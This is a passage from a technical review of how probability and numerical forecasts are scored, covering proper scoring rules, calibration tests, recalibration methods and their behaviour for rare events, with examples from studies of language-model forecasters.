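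Serafini and colleagues avoid this by using the binomial distribution to calculate an exact confidence interval for how often the event happens, then converting it into an interval for the score difference. If that interval includes zero, they express no preference. They tested this on 10,000 imaginary map squares with two forecasts, one giving each square a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. The forecasts imply an average of 10 and 3.3 squares with an earthquake. When 0.1% was correct, the Brier score gave no preference 79% of the time and the log score 70% of the time. When the lower forecast was correct, both gave no preference about 85% of the time. The proper scores almost never favored the wrong forecast.

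### A score that favoured forecasts of zero

The main subject of the earthquake study was the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to rank forecasting models. It treats the forecasters as gamblers who share a pot. If a forecaster gives an earthquake the probability p and the average forecast, including that forecaster's own, is m, the reward is:

p/m − 1 if an earthquake happens

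(1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1 if it doesn't

Higher scores are better, and a forecaster gains by giving a higher probability than the others to whatever happens. The expected reward is (p − m)(q − m) / (m(1 − m)), where p is the forecaster's report, m is the average forecast and q is the true chance. If the average is too high, everyone below it can expect a positive reward, and going lower usually increases that reward. With many forecasters, one person hardly affects the average, so when the average is too high, the best report is close to zero whatever the true chance. If the average is too low, the best report is too high.

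The score is proper when two forecasters compete and it is used only to decide which of them wins. Serafini and colleagues proved that it is improper with three or more. It also fails when researchers compare several models with the same reference model, one at a time, and rank them by their rewards. Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and the reference model forecasts 0.4%. A model that forecasts 0.1% has an expected reward of 0.0009, which is lower than the 0.0010 for a model that forecasts zero.

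In the test with 10,000 squares, the researchers used a reference model with a probability of 0.5%. When the true probability was 0.1%, the gambling score favored a forecast of one-third that value 33% of the time and almost never favored the correct forecast. The researchers then simulated earthquakes from a real five-year forecast for Italy, which covered 8,993 map squares. When the reference model's probabilities were five times too high, the score favored forecasts that scaled down every true probability over the correct forecast.

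The gambling score is flawed because it rewards forecasters in proportion to their distance from the average, without a penalty that grows as they move further from it. Comparing forecasters doesn't in itself cause this flaw. Subtracting a rival's Brier score from one's own, for example, leaves the best report unchanged, because the rival's score doesn't depend on that report.

### Infinite penalties and clipping

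A forecaster who gives an event zero probability is treating it as impossible, and should be willing to bet against it at any odds. On this view, the log score's infinite penalty is fair if the event happens. But in practice, the penalty makes the score fragile. One misread question or typing error can make a forecaster's average infinite, however good the other forecasts were, and if two forecasters each make such a mistake, the score can no longer rank them.

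The usual solution is to clip the probabilities by raising any below a floor, such as 0.1%, to that floor. This makes every score finite, but the result can depend heavily on the floor. The table applies three floors to N, with the rest of the probability on "flat".

| Floor for "up" and "down" | N's log score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 1 in a million | 1.38 |

An uninformed forecaster who gives each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance scores 1.10. N beats this forecaster if the floor is 0.1% but loses if it is 0.0001%, though neither forecaster has changed a forecast. A floor of 5% would make N identical to B.

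Clipping also gives all forecasts at or below the floor the same score, so a floor of 0.1% treats forecasts of zero, one in a million and one in a thousand alike. The rule is still proper, because forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but it is no longer strictly proper. Evaluators should therefore set the floor before seeing the outcomes, put it well below the smallest probability that matters, and report how many forecasts it changed.

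The argument for cautious forecasts is stronger when some recorded answers are wrong. Paleka and colleagues analyse an example in which the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a fixed share e of the recorded answers is wrong. A forecaster who reports the true chances has an expected log score of 0.5 + e, where lower is better. The forecaster can improve on this by never going below 2e/(1 + 2e) or above 1/(1 + 2e). If 5% of answers are wrong, the best limits are about 9% and 91%, and they lower the expected score from 0.550 to 0.545. Error rates of this size are realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved.

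They conclude that wrong answers stop the log score from being strictly proper. It may be more accurate to say the score is still proper, but for a different question. The best report is now the chance that the answer will be recorded as "yes", which is never below e.

With rare events, that chance can depend more on recording errors than on the event. Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and 1% of recorded answers are wrong. About 1.1% of the answers will then be "yes", and ten out of eleven of those will be wrong. Changing the scoring rule wouldn't help, but there are few enough "yes" answers for people to check them by hand.

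### Averages dominated by coin flips

Most sets of questions mix near-certainties with questions that could go either way. If an event's true probability is q, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a question with a 50% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance.

This makes it risky to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts had a median Brier score of 0.168 for one set of risks, based on a model of smoking, and 0.054 for another, based on a model of osteoporosis. Adding 10 percentage points to every osteoporosis forecast raised that score only to 0.064, which was still far better than the score for the perfect smoking forecasts.

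Paleka and colleagues show that the same thing can distort a comparison on a single set of questions. Half of their 100 questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but gives 50% on each of the others. Another gives 5% on every 5% question but improves its Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The last column below adds log scores, assuming that the second forecaster's improvement comes from calibrated forecasts of about 82% for one side or the other.

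| Forecaster | Brier, coin flips | Brier, rare events | Average Brier | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates on everything | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 | 0.446 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 | 0.338 |

The forecaster who is better on coin flips gets a much better Brier score, even though the other predicted every rare event without a false alarm. The second forecaster can't close the gap by improving on rare events, because their Brier score on those is already zero, the best possible. The gap almost disappears under the log score.

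Whether this is a fault depends on the stakes. The average Brier score gives an error of 10 percentage points the same penalty on every question. That may be reasonable for a mixed set of political questions, but if the rare events are earthquakes or serious failures of an AI system, most people would want the forecaster who anticipated them. The simplest remedy is to report scores separately for groups of questions with different base rates. The groups should be based on what people knew beforehand, since grouping by outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. Another partial remedy is to use skill scores, which compare a forecaster's error with that of a simple reference forecaster. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together, because each has different weaknesses.

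### Weighting low probabilities

Another remedy is to choose a proper score that puts more weight on low probabilities. Every proper score for yes-or-no questions averages the losses from many possible decisions. Suppose someone takes a precaution whenever the forecast is above a threshold c. An unnecessary precaution gives a loss of c, and failing to take a necessary one gives a loss of 1 − c. With these losses, c is the probability at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. A proper score adds up the losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1, and a weight function sets how much each threshold counts.

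The Brier score gives every decision threshold the same weight. It therefore hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%, because the two lead to different decisions only for people whose thresholds lie between them, and that range covers less than 1% of all thresholds. The log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

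The beta family, which Buja and colleagues introduced in 2005, provides many other choices. Its weight is proportional to:

c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1)

Setting α and β to 1 weights all probabilities equally, which gives the Brier score up to a constant factor. Setting both to 8 concentrates the weight around 50%. The rule with α = 2 and β = 8, called Beta(2,8), puts more weight on low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%.

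Beta(2,8) gives little weight to very low probabilities, because its weight falls to zero as the threshold c approaches zero. Only about 0.3% of its weight lies below a threshold of 1%, compared with 1% of the Brier score's, so it is less sensitive than the Brier score for events with a chance of one in a thousand. A beta rule puts increasing weight on ever smaller probabilities only if α is below 1. The Itakura-Saito and shifted-power losses serve a similar purpose for estimates of how often a language model fails.

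If the forecasts will inform a specific decision, evaluators can choose the weights to suit it. For example, a company that would withdraw an AI system if the yearly chance of a serious incident exceeded 0.1% could put most of the weight on thresholds near 0.1%. If it put all the weight on 0.1% itself, the score would be proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts on the same side of 0.1% would get the same score for a given outcome.

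Threshold-weighted scores apply the same idea to ordered categories and numbers. The ranked probability score adds a Brier score for "did it fall?" to one for "did it fall or stay flat?". An investor who cares only about losses could give the second question no weight. N then scores 0.050, B 0.048 and S 0.037. For numbers, the continuous ranked probability score adds up Brier scores over every threshold, and a weighted version can emphasise the highest or lowest values.

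These weights apply to every question, whatever happens. Weighting questions by their outcomes instead makes a proper score improper. Suppose an analyst multiplies the score by ten whenever the quantity moves. Under the rule given by Lerch and colleagues, the best report multiplies each true probability by its weight, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. On a quiet question with true chances of 1.25% / 97.5% / 1.25%, the best report would be about 10% / 80% / 10%.

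In their simulation, the extremist's exaggerated forecasts won when only the highest 5% of outcomes counted. A threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score that emphasises the same high values ranked the extremist last, with 0.575. The forecaster who knows the predictable part came first, with 0.018, but the forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution scored 0.019. The weighted score therefore removes the reward for exaggeration but barely separates these two forecasters.

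Weighted scores do not necessarily require less data to detect a difference between forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one whose extremes were slightly wrong, and found that tests with the ordinary log score were often at least as good as tests with weighted scores. Theory helps explain this: when one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test between them compares the probabilities they assigned to the observed outcomes, as the log score does. The best reason to use weights is that some errors matter more than others.

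Waghmare and Ziegel describe a proof that, under weak conditions, a forecast can be wrong about how quickly extreme outcomes become less likely and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Even with a well-chosen scoring rule, a good average score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about outcomes far more extreme than any in the data.

### Training one model on five proper rules

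Developers also use scoring rules as rewards when they train language models to forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper rule matters. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the company's software produced the questions.

They trained five versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a certain date. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. For each training question, the model produced eight forecasts, and the training made forecasts that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. The versions differed only in the reward, which was the log score, the Brier score, Beta(2,8), Beta(8,8) or the spherical score. The spherical score divides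 the probability p given to the actual outcome by the square root of p² + (1 − p)².

All five rules are strictly proper, so with unlimited training they should lead to the same forecasts. But training ran for only 200 steps, and the rules differ in how strongly they reward or punish a particular forecast. Under Beta(8,8), for example, less than 1% of the weight lies below 20%, so the reward hardly changes when a forecast moves from 5% to 15%.

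The answer was "yes" for 28.5% of the test questions, and the last row of the table below follows from that base rate. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency across ten groups of forecasts. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
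|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No extra training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 0.598 | 0.2038 | 0 | 0.500 |

Training with any of the five rules improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. The differences between the trained versions are much less certain. The Brier-trained version has the best Brier score, but it leads the log-trained version by only 0.0005, while the 95% confidence interval for the log-trained version's improvement over the original model runs from 0.012 to 0.030.

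The main comparison also used only one training run for each rule, so chance in training may explain some of the differences. The researchers repeated the log and Brier versions three times each. The log-trained models then had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and discrimination was identical. Their average calibration error was still lower, 0.043 against 0.066, but the worst log-trained model had a higher calibration error than the best Brier-trained model.

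A difference in the type of error held up better. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split forecasting errors into systematic bias, random noise and lack of information. In the repeated runs, the log-trained models had less bias and noise, while the Brier-trained models used more relevant information. If this is right, the Brier score could be the better reward when users plan to average several forecasts, since averaging reduces noise. But the evidence comes from one model and one set of questions, and the researchers did not tune the training settings separately for each rule.

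The study is also weak evidence about rare events. The base rate was 28.5%, so the models could learn mostly about moderate probabilities, and the researchers warn that Beta(2,8) in particular may behave differently at other base rates. They also clipped all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% before calculating the rewards, so the models could not learn to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million under any of the five rules.

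## Calibration tests when most forecasts are near zero

A proper score improves with both calibration and discrimination, so an average score doesn't show which one a forecaster lacks, whereas calibration tests measure only calibration.

### Four tests

Like the Brier score, all four common tests use only the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0.

To make a reliability diagram, the evaluator groups forecasts with similar probabilities into bins, then plots a point for each bin with its average forecast on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses larger points for bins with more forecasts, which helps readers ignore points based on only a few questions.

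The usual names for the two sides of the diagonal are confusing near zero. That paper labels points above the diagonal "underconfidence", because the events happened more often than forecast. But someone who gives 1% to events that happen 5% of the time is too sure they won't happen, which most people would call overconfidence. The label makes more sense in diagrams like those in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which plot a model's confidence in its own answer against how often that answer was right. For rare events, it is clearer to call the forecasts too low or too high.

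Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |o_k − p_k|

Here n is the number of forecasts, n_k is the number in bin k, p_k is the average forecast in that bin and o_k is the share of those events that happened. Perfect calibration gives zero. The result depends on the choice of bins, and the formula doesn't adjust for chance.

The test that the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986 needs no bins. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, she can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p) on each question. The test measures how far her actual total is from the expected total, in standard deviations:

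Z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √( Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p) )

The numerator of Z is the actual total squared error minus the total expected from calibrated forecasts, since (y − p)² − p(1 − p) simplifies to (y − p)(1 − 2p) when y is 0 or 1. With many independent questions, calibrated forecasts give a Z beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

The regression test, which goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1958, fits a line to the log-odds, or logit, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

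logit(chance of the event) = a + b × logit(p)

The test returns an intercept a and a slope b, with standard errors. Calibrated forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the intercept is 0, a slope below 1 means the forecasts were too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they were too close to 50%. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the forecasts were too high.

The table applies these tests to the 1,000 invented questions, for the event that the quantity stays flat.

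| Forecaster | Forecast of "flat" | Observed frequency | ECE | Z | Intercept, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 90% | 0.10 | infinite | undefined |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | slope undefined |
| S | 60% or 97.5% | 60% or 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |

N fails, because it gives "flat" a 100% chance and only 90% of the outcomes are flat. Its forecasts imply no variance in the outcomes, so the denominator of Z is zero and a single move refutes them. The regression can't use N's forecasts, since the log-odds of 100% are infinite. It also can't estimate a slope for B, because B's forecasts never vary, but with the slope fixed at 1, B's intercept is zero.

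B and S are both perfectly calibrated, so no calibration test can detect that only S can identify the 200 questions on which a move is most likely.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote *The Finley Affair*, showed how to separate the two qualities within the Brier score. Group the questions by forecast, and let o be the base rate of the event. Then:

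Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k / n) × (p_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / n) × (o_k − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the frequency of the event differs between groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. The formula is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same, and approximate when the groups are bins of similar forecasts.

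Each term is the sum of its values for the three categories. The share of flat outcomes is 30 percentage points below the base rate on the signal questions and 7.5 points above it on the quiet ones, so "flat" contributes 0.2 × 0.30² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0225 to S's resolution. "Up" and "down" add about 0.010 each, for a total of 0.043.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
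|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.015 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| S | 0 | 0.043 | 0.185 | 0.142 |
| D, as certainties | 0.158 | 0.043 | 0.185 | 0.300 |

S's advantage over B comes entirely from resolution. D sorts the questions into the same three groups as S, so it has the same resolution. It still has the worst Brier score, because its certain forecasts are badly calibrated. Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix with a record of past forecasts. B's lack of resolution is harder to fix, because nothing in its forecasts shows which questions differ from the rest.

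*LLM-as-a-Prophet* treats Murphy's reliability term and ECE as the same thing, but reliability squares the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies, and ECE doesn't. This matters near zero, where the gaps are small and squaring makes them much smaller. If a forecaster says 0.1% and the event happens 1% of the time, the gap adds 0.009 to ECE but only 0.00008 to reliability. Both numbers are small, even though the forecasts were ten times too low.

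### When the better forecaster looks worse calibrated

Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and two forecasters. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. The other gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest about 0.5% each. One of the five front-runners wins.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
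| Favours the front-runners | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

For the forecaster who favours the front-runners, ECE is (0.05 × 10 points) + (0.95 × 0.5 points), or about 1 percentage point. Her forecasts do better on both proper scores but worse on ECE than the forecasts that required no knowledge of the candidates.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that calibration can penalise useful forecasting. ECE does so here, but much of the problem comes from the sample. All 100 questions depend on one election, which exactly one cardinal wins, so giving everyone 1% produces a perfect ECE whoever wins. At most one of the five front-runners can win, so the observed frequency in the 10% bin must be 0% or 20%, however good the forecasts are. Only a series of elections could show whether her 10% was right.

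Paleka and colleagues add that something similar happens even when the questions are unrelated. One reason is that the frequency in every bin differs from the forecast by chance, and ECE counts each gap as an error whether the frequency is too high or too low. A forecaster who divides the questions into more groups has fewer questions in each, and so more of these gaps.

This effect doesn't appear in the invented data set because the outcomes there match the true chances exactly. If the outcomes were random and ECE were computed with one bin for each distinct forecast, B's average ECE for the event "up" would be about 0.5 percentage points and S's about 0.8. S would usually look slightly worse calibrated than B, even though S reports the true chance on every question.

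The evaluator can correct for this by assuming that the forecaster's probabilities are right, drawing random outcomes from them 1,000 times and calculating ECE each time. If the forecaster's actual ECE is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, that is evidence of miscalibration. The simulation has to reproduce any dependence between questions, so for the papal election it should draw one winner each time, not 100 independent answers.

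### Bins and small numbers

Reliability diagrams often use ten bins of equal width, from 0–10% to 90–100%. When most forecasts are near zero, nearly all of them fall in the lowest bin. S's forecasts of a rise are 1.25%, 5% or 35%, so 900 of the 1,000 share that bin, even though the 5% forecasts are four times as high as the 1.25% ones.

A wide bin can also hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to 500 events and 3% to another 500, but 2% of each group happen. A bin containing both groups would look calibrated, because the average forecast and the observed rate are both 2%, even though the forecaster's distinction between the groups is worthless.

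| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| ECE with ten equal-width bins | 0 |
| ECE with equal-count bins | 0.01 |
| Spiegelhalter's Z | 0.05 |
| Slope in the regression test | 0, about 2.5 standard errors below 1 |

Equal-width bins hide the miscalibration because all the forecasts fall in one bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 2%. Spiegelhalter's test doesn't detect it either, because the forecasts that were too low cancel out those that were too high. Equal-count bins, which divide the ranked forecasts into groups of the same size, reveal it by separating the 1% forecasts from the 3% forecasts. The regression test also detects it.

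Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each one in its own bin. Whenever the event is more frequent in one bin than in the next one up, it merges the two. It stops when the event's frequency never falls from one bin to the next.

This method needs a lot of data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* suggests more than 1,000 cases, and even that may be too few for rare events, since 1,000 forecasts of 1% imply only about ten events. Isotonic regression also assigns a frequency of exactly zero to every forecast below the lowest one for which the event happened, so using the result to correct future forecasts would change any in that range to 0%.

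Choosing better bins doesn't solve the problem of having too few events. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% probability to each of 200 independent events, about two should happen, but there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none will. Seeing none therefore doesn't refute the forecasts. The chance of seeing none falls below 5% only with at least 299 forecasts of 1%, or 2,995 forecasts of 0.1%.

Forecasts that are too low are also hard to detect. With 200 forecasts of 1%, a test at the 5% level rejects them only if at least six events occur. If the true chance is 3%, that happens only 56% of the time, so the test would miss a threefold error in almost half of cases.

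Spiegelhalter's test can reject forecasts too readily when so few events are expected. Five events among the 200 give a Z of 2.13. Under the normal distribution, the chance of a result at least that high is 1.7%, but the exact chance of five or more events is 5.2%. For small numbers of events, evaluators should use the binomial distribution or a simulation instead.

### How well calibrated language models are near zero

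*LLM-as-a-Prophet* measured the calibration of 23 language models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, a US prediction market, that ended before October 11, 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.041, while the market's prices had 0.069. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 was close to the market's 0.187. Claude's was worse, at 0.194, despite its better calibration, so the market's prices must have been better than Claude's forecasts at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

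OpenAI's o3 had the best calibration. It did much better than the worst model in the two extreme bins, 0–10% and 90–100%, where its forecasts were almost always on the correct side of 50%, and about the same in the middle bins. Extreme forecasts were common, which helps explain why o3 also had a better Brier score. Calibration also requires events to happen as often as forecast, so if the forecasts in the lowest bin average 5%, one in twenty of those events should happen. A bin that wide can't show whether events forecast at 1% happen less often than those forecast at 8%.

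Other evidence suggests that models have trouble with near-certainties. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten models about 150 Kalshi questions at five points while each question was open, without showing them the market price. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, every model with web search did worse than the market, with a Brier score 1.7 to 2.7 times as high. When the price was between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten did better than the market.

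These ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the market's error is tiny when its forecast is nearly certain and correct. Lee and colleagues also give no margins of error for these comparisons. But the pattern held for all ten models. The models may be too cautious, or they may have missed information already reflected in the market price.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) gives some evidence of excessive caution, which it describes as a failure mode of Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents, although its title presents such cases as rare.

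Models can also be far too confident about events that rarely happen. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it resolved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Always giving the actual success rate of about 10% would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew that rate in advance.

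The study puts the chance of nine or fewer successes at about 1 in 10²⁴ if the model's probabilities were right and the problems were independent. Some solutions settled two or three linked problems, so the problems weren't fully independent, but that can hardly explain why there were so few successes. When a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. The estimates were therefore much too high to use as probabilities, but they would have helped someone decide which problems to try first.

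### Recalibration

If a forecaster's errors follow a pattern, an evaluator can estimate that pattern from past questions and correct new forecasts. The most common method is Platt scaling, which uses the same equation as the regression test. It fits the intercept a and slope b to past forecasts and outcomes, then replaces each new forecast p with the probability whose log-odds are a + b × logit(p).

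Platt scaling can improve calibration substantially. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) applied it to a conventional statistical model that predicted whether new employees would stay for 90 days. Across ten equal-count bins, the average gap between prediction and outcome fell from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, and by similar amounts at two others. The researchers fitted the correction on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, because a correction nearly always looks good on the data used to fit it.

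Platt scaling improves calibration but not discrimination, because with a positive slope it leaves the forecasts in the same order. It therefore can't make up for knowledge a model lacks. When *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated several language models, calibration error fell but the models' ability to rank outcomes barely changed.

Isotonic regression is the main alternative to Platt scaling. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports almost identical Brier scores for the two methods, 0.0756 for isotonic regression and 0.0757 for Platt scaling, on 4,974 questions whose forecasts didn't come from a language model.

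Some forecasting systems use a fixed correction instead of fitting one. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages several forecasts and then multiplies the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), which pushes every forecast away from 50%. This gave the best Brier score of the corrections tested. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same multiplier to other averaged forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154. Whether forecasts need to be more extreme depends on the model and the questions, so a fixed multiplier risks making them less accurate.

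Correcting forecasts by multiplying their log-odds by √3 is riskier near zero. It turns 40% into 33%, 10% into 2.2% and 1% into 0.035%. If the true probability was 1%, the corrected forecast is almost 30 times too low, but the expected Brier score rises by less than 0.0001. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that the correction is safe for rare events. In *AIA Forecaster*, the larger gains came from forecasts near the middle of the probability range.

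A fitted correction can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model is overconfident on political questions but right to give 1% to a set of very unlikely events. A single fit to all the questions might have a slope of 0.5, which would turn those 1% forecasts into 9%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) makes the same objection in another field, that a single Platt fit assumes calibration errors are uniform across a task.

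*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) addresses this problem in a forecasting system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Murphy tested the system on 400 ForecastBench questions from nine sources, including prediction markets, share prices and Wikipedia. His version of Platt scaling uses the same slope for all questions but a different intercept for each source. In the example above, a separate intercept for the unlikely events could bring the 9% back down to 1%.

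The table shows the results for questions based on data series, where some types of event almost never happen. Murphy reports these results on a transformed scale, so the Brier scores in the table are approximate conversions.

| Forecaster | No correction | One Platt fit | Separate intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone, given base rates | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.186 |
| Gemini alone, without base rates | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
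| Full system, with base rates and market prices | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Separate intercepts helped most when Gemini had the base rates but no search or other tools. Murphy's explanation is that a single fit pulls extreme forecasts too far towards the middle for sources with very high or low base rates. However, giving Gemini the base rates had made its forecasts much worse, and the correction reversed only part of that decline. For the full system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

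The gains may also be somewhat overstated. Many questions cover the same quantity on several dates, and Murphy left out only one date at a time when fitting the correction, so the other dates for the same question could influence the fit.

A separate intercept for each source may still be too coarse. ForecastBench's Wikipedia questions include some about whether a vaccine will exist for a particular disease, with a base rate of about 0%, and others about whether a swimming record will stand, with a base rate of 99%. One intercept moves both kinds of forecast in the same direction, although they may need opposite corrections.

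Smaller groups would fix this, but each would contain fewer events. In a group where the event has never happened, the best-fitting intercept is minus infinity, which turns every forecast into zero. Murphy's method prevents this by penalising large differences between sources. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* uses the overall fit for any group without past outcomes, and makes no correction until it has 150 outcomes in total.

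## Numerical forecasts close to zero

Researchers usually grade forecasts of a single number, such as next week's return on a share, by mean squared error, the squared difference between forecast and outcome averaged over questions. A forecast of zero does well on this measure, and forecasters who score worse than it may still have useful information.

### Why zero is hard to beat

Suppose a share's weekly return has a true average of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 4%. A forecast's expected squared error is the variance, 16, plus the squared difference between the forecast and the true average.

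| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.04 |
| 0.2% | 16.00 |
| 0.4% | 16.04 |
| 1% | 16.64 |

Knowing the true average exactly reduces the error by only 0.25%. A forecaster who correctly expects a small rise but forecasts 1% does worse than one who forecasts zero.

Out-of-sample R-squared (R²) expresses the comparison with zero as a single number. If y is the outcome and f the forecast:

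R² = 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σy²

Out-of-sample R² is calculated on outcomes that were not used to fit the model. A forecast of zero scores 0, perfect forecasts score 1, and a negative score means the model's squared errors were larger in total than those from forecasting zero. Some researchers compare forecasts with the past average return instead, but *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) uses zero because past averages are noisy for individual shares.

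To apply R² to the 1,000 invented questions, we can set every rise at 5%, every fall at −5% and every flat outcome at 0%. The true average on a signal-up question is then 1.5%, because 35% of outcomes are +5% and 5% are −5%. S always forecasts the true average, which is 1.5%, −1.5% or 0%. D and E forecast a 5% move in whichever direction they predict.

| Forecaster | Squared error | R² | Absolute error |
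|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| S | 2.05 | 18% | 0.59 |
| D | 4.50 | −80% | 0.80 |
| E | 24.50 | −880% | 4.70 |

D's forecasts are just too large. Multiplying them all by 0.3 would turn them into S's and raise D's R² from −80% to 18%.

*The Mean Squared Prediction Error Paradox* (Pincheira and Hardy, 2021) shows when an informative forecast has a higher mean squared error than a constant forecast of zero. If forecasts and outcomes both average zero, the informative forecast has the lower error only if its correlation with the outcome is more than half the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to the outcome's. D's correlation is 0.42, but its forecasts vary so much that it would need a correlation above 0.71.

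They also prove that this can't happen if a forecaster's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the forecasts. An evaluator can check both conditions by fitting a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. As in the regression test of calibration, a slope below 1, such as D's slope of 0.3, means the forecasts are too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small.

The last column of the table shows the average absolute error, which ignores the sign of each error without squaring it. N beats S on this measure, even though S forecasts the true averages. Forecasting the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, gives the lowest expected absolute error, and the median is zero on all 1,000 questions.

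In a more realistic example, Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" forecast the true average for each day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day, about a twentieth of the long-run average. The statistician had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A few very large values had pulled the average up to more than twice the median.

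Gneiting concludes that it is not meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and choose the error measure afterwards. Evaluators should either tell forecasters the scoring formula in advance, or ask for a specific quantity, such as the average or the median, and score it with a formula that suits that quantity.

### How directional accuracy limits R²

A short calculation shows that a forecaster can often predict the direction of share prices slightly better than chance and still have an R² near zero.

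Suppose every forecast is either +m or −m, and the forecaster gets the direction right with probability a, regardless of the size of the actual change. Let A be the average absolute change and Q the average squared change.

1. A forecast of f reduces the squared error by 2fy − f² compared with zero.
2. The product fy is m|y| when the direction is right and −m|y| when it is wrong, so its average is m(2a − 1)A.
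3. The average reduction is therefore 2m(2a − 1)A − m². It is largest when m = (2a − 1)A, where it equals (2a − 1)²A².
4. Dividing by Q, the squared error of a zero forecast, gives the best possible R².

R² = (2a − 1)² × A²/Q

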